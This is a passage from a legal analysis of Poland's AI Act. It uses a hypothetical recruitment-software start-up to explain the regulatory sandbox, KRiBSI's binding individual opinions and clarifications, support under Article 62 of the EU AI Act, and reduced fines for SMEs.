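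The published Act keeps both cooperation clauses that Wróblewski criticised almost unchanged. Article 92 may have been added late to address part of his complaint, since the government's memorandum does not mention UODO's opinions. But Article 92 sets no deadline for these opinions and does not oblige KRiBSI to follow them. KRiBSI might want Sitko to keep rejected applications so that officials can examine them for bias, while UODO wanted Sitko to delete them. The Act has no procedure for resolving such a conflict, so Sitko would have to bring the two offices together itself.

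### Duties during the test

Article 98 gives each participant four duties. Sitko must tell users, and anyone else the project affects or may affect, that it is taking part in the sandbox and on what terms. It must publish its participation and the conditions of its admission on its website. It must tell KRiBSI without delay about any change in the project's legal or factual circumstances, such as an employer dropping out. It must also submit a yearly report on the project.

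The duty to inform covers job candidates as well as recruiters, because the ranking affects the candidates. The Act does not require their consent or prescribe how a participant should inform them. The Ombudsman for Children wanted participants to explain projects in language that children could understand. She also proposed capping children at 5% of the users whom a project may affect, unless she had approved the project and it met higher safety standards. The ministry deleted the provision on the user limit that she had wanted to amend. It responded to her proposal on language by again pointing to the European Commission's implementing act. Article 98 contains no special rule for children, so if KRiBSI admitted a school app, for example, it would have to set one through the conditions of admission.

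A yearly reporting duty does not fit a sandbox that lasts six to twelve months. Sitko will leave before a year has passed, and even the longest project will finish just as its first report falls due. The drafters may have been thinking of KRiBSI's own annual reports to the EU. The sensible reading is that each participant submits one report at the end, but KRiBSI should set a date for it in the admission decision so that nobody breaches the duty by accident. According to the memorandum, participants also publish these reports, but the Act only requires them to send the reports to KRiBSI.

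Chapter 7 has no provision for extending a project past twelve months. Under Article 58 of the AI Act, the common EU rules should let authorities extend participation where a project's complexity and scale justify it, so those rules may override the Polish limit.

### Inspection and exclusion

KRiBSI may inspect whether a participant meets the conditions of its admission. Most of the ordinary inspection rules apply, including the criminal penalty for obstruction, a fine or restriction of liberty. The AI Act's protection covers only administrative fines, so it would not apply to this penalty. IAB Polska, the internet advertising association, objected during consultation that the draft did not protect confidential information well enough when firms tested new technology. The ministry replied that the inspection rules already respected legally protected secrets.

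Suppose that inspectors find in July 2027 that one employer's recruiters have stopped reading the low-ranked applications, contrary to Sitko's plan. The procedure would then run as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 July | Sitko receives KRiBSI's demand to end the breach |
| 11 August | Earliest deadline, since KRiBSI must allow at least 30 days |
| 16 August | Sitko has not complied and receives the resolution excluding it |
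| 31 August | The exclusion takes effect, after 14 full days |

The breach could therefore continue for seven weeks of a six-month project while real people apply for jobs. KRiBSI can act sooner if the danger is serious. Article 57(11) of the AI Act lets it suspend a test when nothing else can reduce a significant risk, and Polish law has an accelerated procedure, lasting up to seven days, for ordering a firm to stop using a dangerous system.

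The 30 days protect Sitko from exclusion but may not protect it from a fine, because the AI Act's protection applies only if Sitko keeps to the plan throughout. Article 99 removes one of the usual grounds for opening infringement proceedings after a sandbox inspection, but a complaint is still a ground, so one from a rejected candidate could lead to proceedings.

It is also uncertain how an excluded firm could appeal. The competition court in Warsaw hears appeals against KRiBSI's decisions and orders, but KRiBSI excludes a participant by resolution. A court might treat the resolution as a decision, given how much the firm stands to lose.

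### Leaving the sandbox

When a project ends, KRiBSI evaluates it and prepares a confirmation of participation and a final report. Article 100 sets no deadline for this work and requires KRiBSI to deliver the confirmation but not the report. But Article 57(7) of the AI Act entitles participants to the report, which must cover the activities, the results and the lessons learned.

A provider can use the report as evidence that its system complies with the law, but the report does not certify compliance. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the independent organisations that assess certain products) must take it into account favourably, to speed up conformity assessment within reason. A maker of medical software that needs a notified body's approval could save time. Sitko will gain less, since providers of recruitment systems assess their own systems' conformity. It will mainly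 use the report if an authority later questions the product.

Article 101 also lets participants request a free individual opinion on the tested system. They have 90 days from delivery of the confirmation to do so, and KRiBSI must answer within 14 days of the request. Ordinary applicants pay PLN 150 and wait 30 days, or 60 in complicated cases, but if KRiBSI misses the deadline, the law treats the applicant's own view as accepted. This rule does not apply to former participants, who can only press for an answer if the 14 days pass without one. A firm confident of its legal position might therefore prefer to pay the PLN 150 and apply in the ordinary way.

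Sitko finishes testing on 31 October 2027. If it receives its confirmation on 30 November, it can request the free opinion until 28 February 2028. Each request may cover only one issue, and the same firm must wait 30 days before making another, so Sitko asks the question that matters most to its customers, which is whether having a recruiter read every application satisfies the human oversight requirement. It submits the request on 6 December and should have an answer by 20 December. The rules for recruitment systems have applied since 2 December, so Sitko has to decide whether to delay its launch until it has the answer.

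## Other support for start-ups and small firms

Under Articles 8–17 of the Polish Act, a firm can ask KRiBSI for a binding individual opinion without joining the sandbox. Former sandbox participants receive these opinions faster and free of charge. These rules took effect on 28 October 2026.

### How to request an individual opinion

Anyone who must comply with the AI Act or the Polish Act, or who is planning an activity that would bring them under either law, may request an opinion. This includes distributors, which cannot apply for a sandbox place.

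Suppose Sitko asks its question about human oversight in early 2027 instead of waiting until after the sandbox. The request would go as follows:

1. Sitko pays PLN 150 before filing.
2. It describes the facts in full, keeping to one issue. The facts may be current or planned.
3. It gives its own legal view. Here it argues that the oversight is sufficient because the recruiter can ignore the ranking.
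4. It declares that the same facts are not the subject of proceedings against it before another authority or a court. If the declaration is false, the opinion has no legal effect.
5. It files the request on 1 February. If something is missing, KRiBSI gives it seven days to supply it.
6. KRiBSI must answer by 3 March, or by 2 April if it tells Sitko that the case is particularly complicated.

If KRiBSI misses the deadline, the legal view in Sitko's request becomes the opinion, and Sitko gets its PLN 150 back. That view is therefore the part of the request most worth a lawyer's time, because any careless wording in it would become binding too.

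Article 12 sets no date by which KRiBSI must announce that a case is complicated, so an applicant that has heard nothing after 30 days should check before relying on silence. KRiBSI must both issue and deliver the opinion on time, but the rule on silence mentions only issuing. An opinion dated on the thirtieth day and delivered on the thirty-third could therefore cause a dispute.

Under Article 8, KRiBSI "may" issue opinions. The February 2025 draft had the same wording, which the electronics and telecommunications chamber KIGEiT (2025) quoted in its comments. KRiBSI still has little freedom to refuse, because ignoring a valid request also results in an opinion. The main exception is a matter that an authority or court is already handling or has already decided.

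By early November, the Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji had opened its online service for opinions, but its homepage gave no figures on requests. The Komisja had until 27 November to answer even a request filed on the first possible day. The first official count of opinions issued should appear in the chair's report to the Sejm on the previous year, due by 31 March 2027.

### Whom an opinion binds and for how long

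An opinion binds KRiBSI and any other state body that KRiBSI consulted about the case. It covers only the facts in the request, so Sitko loses the benefit of the opinion if the recruiters stop reading every application. Courts, authorities that KRiBSI did not consult and authorities in other member states can still disagree.

The binding effect fits awkwardly with the rule on silence. If KRiBSI consulted UODO and then missed the deadline, a literal reading of Article 13 would bind UODO to a view that only Sitko had written. That reading is hard to defend, at least for personal data, because UODO is independent under EU law.

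KRiBSI may change or revoke an opinion it finds incorrect, for example after a court ruling or new European Commission guidelines. It may also revoke an opinion that it should not have issued because of other proceedings, and declare an opinion lapsed if it conflicts with KRiBSI's general clarifications. Article 13 forbids changing an opinion that has had, or could have, irreversible effects. However, it mentions only changes, so KRiBSI could argue that it may still revoke such an opinion.

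Article 15(5) protects a firm from adverse consequences for following an opinion it requested, up to the time KRiBSI changes or withdraws it. If KRiBSI changed its opinion on human oversight in May 2028, it could not fine Sitko for following the original in the months before. But the Act provides no transition period, so Sitko would immediately have to adapt software already in use. The protection covers only the applicant, so employers that use Sitko's software would need their own opinions. As in the sandbox, a rejected candidate could still sue.

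In November 2024, the IT and telecommunications chamber PIIT (2024) objected that the bill did not specify the legal form of individual interpretations or any way to challenge them. The Act, as published in Dziennik Ustaw, only partly resolves this. It sets out a detailed procedure and requires KRiBSI to revoke opinions by formal order, but it expressly rules out a complaint against that order and provides no appeal against an unfavourable opinion. Under Polish tax law, by contrast, a firm can challenge an unfavourable individual interpretation in an administrative court.

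A small company that disagrees with an unfavourable opinion has a poor remedy, because it must ignore the opinion and risk a fine to find out whether KRiBSI was wrong. The ministry could reply that the opinion imposes no duty or penalty, and that the firm can defend its own reading in court if KRiBSI later fines it.

### General clarifications and published answers

KRiBSI also issues clarifications, which explain the law in general rather than for one applicant. It can do so on its own initiative or on request, and it must take into account court rulings and guidance from the European Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Act sets no fee for a clarification and does not limit who may ask, so a trade association could submit one question on behalf of hundreds of members. However, KRiBSI has no deadline to respond, and its failure to reply has no legal effect. No equivalent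 of Article 15(5) protects a firm that follows a clarification.

KRiBSI must publish both opinions and clarifications, without names or trade secrets, and state whether they are still current. Gabriela Bar, a lawyer specialising in new technologies, told Rzeczpospolita (*Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce*, 2026) that firms often have a rule but don't know how it applies to their system and business model. She thought individual opinions could be one of the most practical instruments in the Act, and that publishing them could in time show the whole market how the AI Act works in practice. Other firms could use the published opinions for planning, but not as a defence. Competitors may also be able to identify the maker of an unusual product from the facts, even with its name removed.

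*Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a policy brief from the European technology think tank interface, noted that binding opinions go beyond what the AI Act requires and presented them as a potential model for other member states. It analysed the draft of late February 2026, before KRiBSI existed, so its assessment covers the design and not the results. If several states copied the model, a firm selling across the EU could receive conflicting opinions, each binding only in the country that issued it. KRiBSI must consider the European Artificial Intelligence Board's opinions and recommendations, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

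KRiBSI's capacity is a more immediate worry. According to interface, the September 2025 version of the bill provided for a separate office with 100 staff by 2027 and PLN 448 million over ten years. The ministry dropped the separate office after the Ministry of Finance objected, and the Act's ten-year limit is PLN 248 million. PIIT (2025) had argued that an efficient authority needs clear procedures and competent people, whatever institutions are represented on it. The rule on silence makes this more pressing, because if KRiBSI falls behind, applicants' own readings of the AI Act will become binding opinions without being checked.

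### Opinion or sandbox?

For Sitko, the two routes compare as follows:

| | Individual opinion | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | PLN 150 per question, plus any legal advice | No fee, but months of staff time |
| Access | On request | By competition |
| Time | 30 or 60 days | Twelve weeks from notice to admission, then six months of testing |
| What it settles | How KRiBSI applies the law to one set of facts | How the system performs under supervision, and what KRiBSI expects of it |
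| Protection from fines | On the question asked, until KRiBSI changes or withdraws the opinion | During the test, if Sitko keeps to the plan and follows guidance |
| What it leaves open | Whether the system works as Sitko described it | Legal questions that remain after the test |

Sitko has to wait 30 days between requests, but it could still ask three questions between February and early April for PLN 450. It would have ordinary answers by early May, when its sandbox test would only be starting. The second question might be whether an employer that changes the ranking criteria takes on a provider's duties, and the third might be which events the software must log.

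None of these answers would show whether the ranking disadvantages women or older candidates. KRiBSI would have only Sitko's description of the software, and if that description were wrong, the opinion would not cover the real system. An opinion should therefore be the first step for firms that are unsure what the law means, including the many AI makers in the state IT centre's survey that did not know how to classify their systems. Firms unsure how their product behaves need to test it, in the sandbox or elsewhere.

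Sitko could well use both. If it asks about human oversight on 1 February, an ordinary answer arrives by 3 March, in time for the sandbox deadline of 15 March. Sitko can build the answer into its project plan and use the test to examine bias. If KRiBSI takes the full 60 days, the answer comes too late for the offer but before testing starts.

### Recommendations, reports and research money

Articles 102 and 103 give the minister for digital affairs further ways to support AI. Some are duties and others are only powers:

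| Measure | Duty or power | Money set aside in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend best practices for using AI | Duty, without a deadline | No separate amount |
| Commission supervised research institutes to draft the recommendations | Power, but the minister must then give them a grant | No amount |
| Report by 31 March each year on the computing resources AI development needs and its expected energy use | Duty | No separate amount |
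| Fund research, development and preparation for using the results | Power | No amount |
| Provide technology and infrastructure for the sandbox | Power | No amount |

The recommendations implement Article 95 of the AI Act, which encourages voluntary codes of conduct. They could help a small firm that has no compliance department, but following them does not protect the firm in the way an individual opinion would. The computing report goes to the government and to KRiBSI, which publishes it. A start-up could use the report to see what the state expects to need, but the report does not entitle it to any computing time. KRiBSI must also publish its own examples of good practice in businesses and public bodies by the same date each year.

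Article 103 is potentially the most valuable measure for start-ups, but also the least certain. The minister may fund programmes and projects from the state budget, EU cohesion funds, foreign grants and other programmes, but bodies under the minister's control or supervision must run them. A private firm might receive money through them or work as a contractor, but Article 103 does not open a call for applications or entitle any firm to funding. The spending limits in Article 126 do not reserve money for research either. The clearest sum connected with these powers is PLN 35 million, which is for the sandbox portal and test environment rather than grants to start-ups.

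In its *Opinia Krajowej Izby Gospodarczej do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), the Polish Chamber of Commerce (Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza) rejected the October 2024 draft as inadequate to the state of the market and to the action needed in the coming years. It proposed a more active role for KRiBSI, with tasks supporting research, development and commercialisation.

The government's later position was close to this in principle. *Uzasadnienie* described KRiBSI as a body that would strengthen the Polish AI industry as well as supervise it, and Article 6 includes support for innovation, competitiveness and research among its tasks. Point 17, however, gives KRiBSI only modest means of supporting competitiveness and research. It proposes legislation to the minister and publishes the two yearly documents. The minister received the power closest to commercialisation, which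 is to fund the preparation of research results for practical use. Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza therefore got much of the language it wanted, whether or not its opinion was the reason, but KRiBSI did not receive a research budget.

### The help that Article 62 requires

Besides priority access to sandboxes, Article 62 of the AI Act obliges member states to help SMEs through training, advice and access to standard-setting. The Polish Act covers these three duties unevenly.

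EU member states must organise training and awareness activities on the AI Act that suit the needs of SMEs. Article 6 of the Polish Act gives KRiBSI the task of running educational programmes about AI, but does not mention small firms or compliance. A public campaign about deepfakes, for example, would fit the Polish provision but do little to meet the EU duty.

Article 62 also requires states to use existing channels, or create new ones where appropriate, to advise SMEs and answer their questions. Individual opinions partly meet this requirement. They offer more than the article demands for difficult questions, but are poorly suited to simple ones. A three-person start-up that wants to know which form to use should not have to write a legal argument, pay PLN 150 and wait a month. KRiBSI could run a free helpline or mailbox without any change in the law.

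The Act's support for small firms is weakest on standards. Providers whose high-risk systems follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume that they meet the requirements those standards cover, so firms have good reason to help write them. But committee work takes expert time that an 18-person company can hardly spare. Member states must make it easier for SMEs to participate, yet this duty appears neither in KRiBSI's tasks in Article 6 nor in the innovation measures in Chapter 7.

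Article 62 also requires lower conformity assessment fees for SMEs, in proportion to their size and market. Chapter 6 of the Polish Act, which covers the bodies that carry out these assessments, has no rule on such reductions. This gap could affect a small maker of medical software, but not Sitko, which assesses its own system.

These omissions do not in themselves breach EU law, because the duties bind Poland directly and the ministry or KRiBSI can fulfil most of them through ordinary administrative work. But if they do not provide the help, a small firm has no provision in the Polish Act to invoke.

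### Lower maximum fines

For each type of breach, Article 99 of the AI Act sets a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine is the higher of the two for large companies, but the lower for SMEs, including start-ups (Article 99(6)). The Polish Act takes its fines from the AI Act, so this rule applies in Poland without further provisions.

If Sitko has a turnover of EUR 2 million, its position compares with that of a large company as follows:

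| Breach | AI Act limits | Maximum for Sitko | Maximum for a large company with a turnover of EUR 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned AI practice | EUR 35 million or 7% | EUR 140,000 | EUR 35 million |
| Most other duties of providers and deployers | EUR 15 million or 3% | EUR 60,000 | EUR 15 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | EUR 7.5 million or 1% | EUR 20,000 | EUR 7.5 million |

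Sitko's turnover is 1/50 of the large company's, but its maximum fine for most breaches is 1/250 as large. If KRiBSI asks for financial data, Sitko has 14 days to provide it. After that, KRiBSI may estimate the figures itself, and an estimate that is too high would raise the maximum fine.

Article 107 offers further relief to firms of any size. KRiBSI may cut a fine by 10% to 50% if the firm takes the steps set out in an earlier warning within three months of receiving the decision, and if the breach did not cause death or serious harm to health. This would reduce a maximum fine of EUR 60,000 to between EUR 30,000 and EUR 54,000. If the firm shows an important interest, KRiBSI may also postpone payment or allow instalments, with interest charged. This could matter more to a start-up than the reduction, because paying even EUR 30,000 at once might leave it unable to pay salaries.
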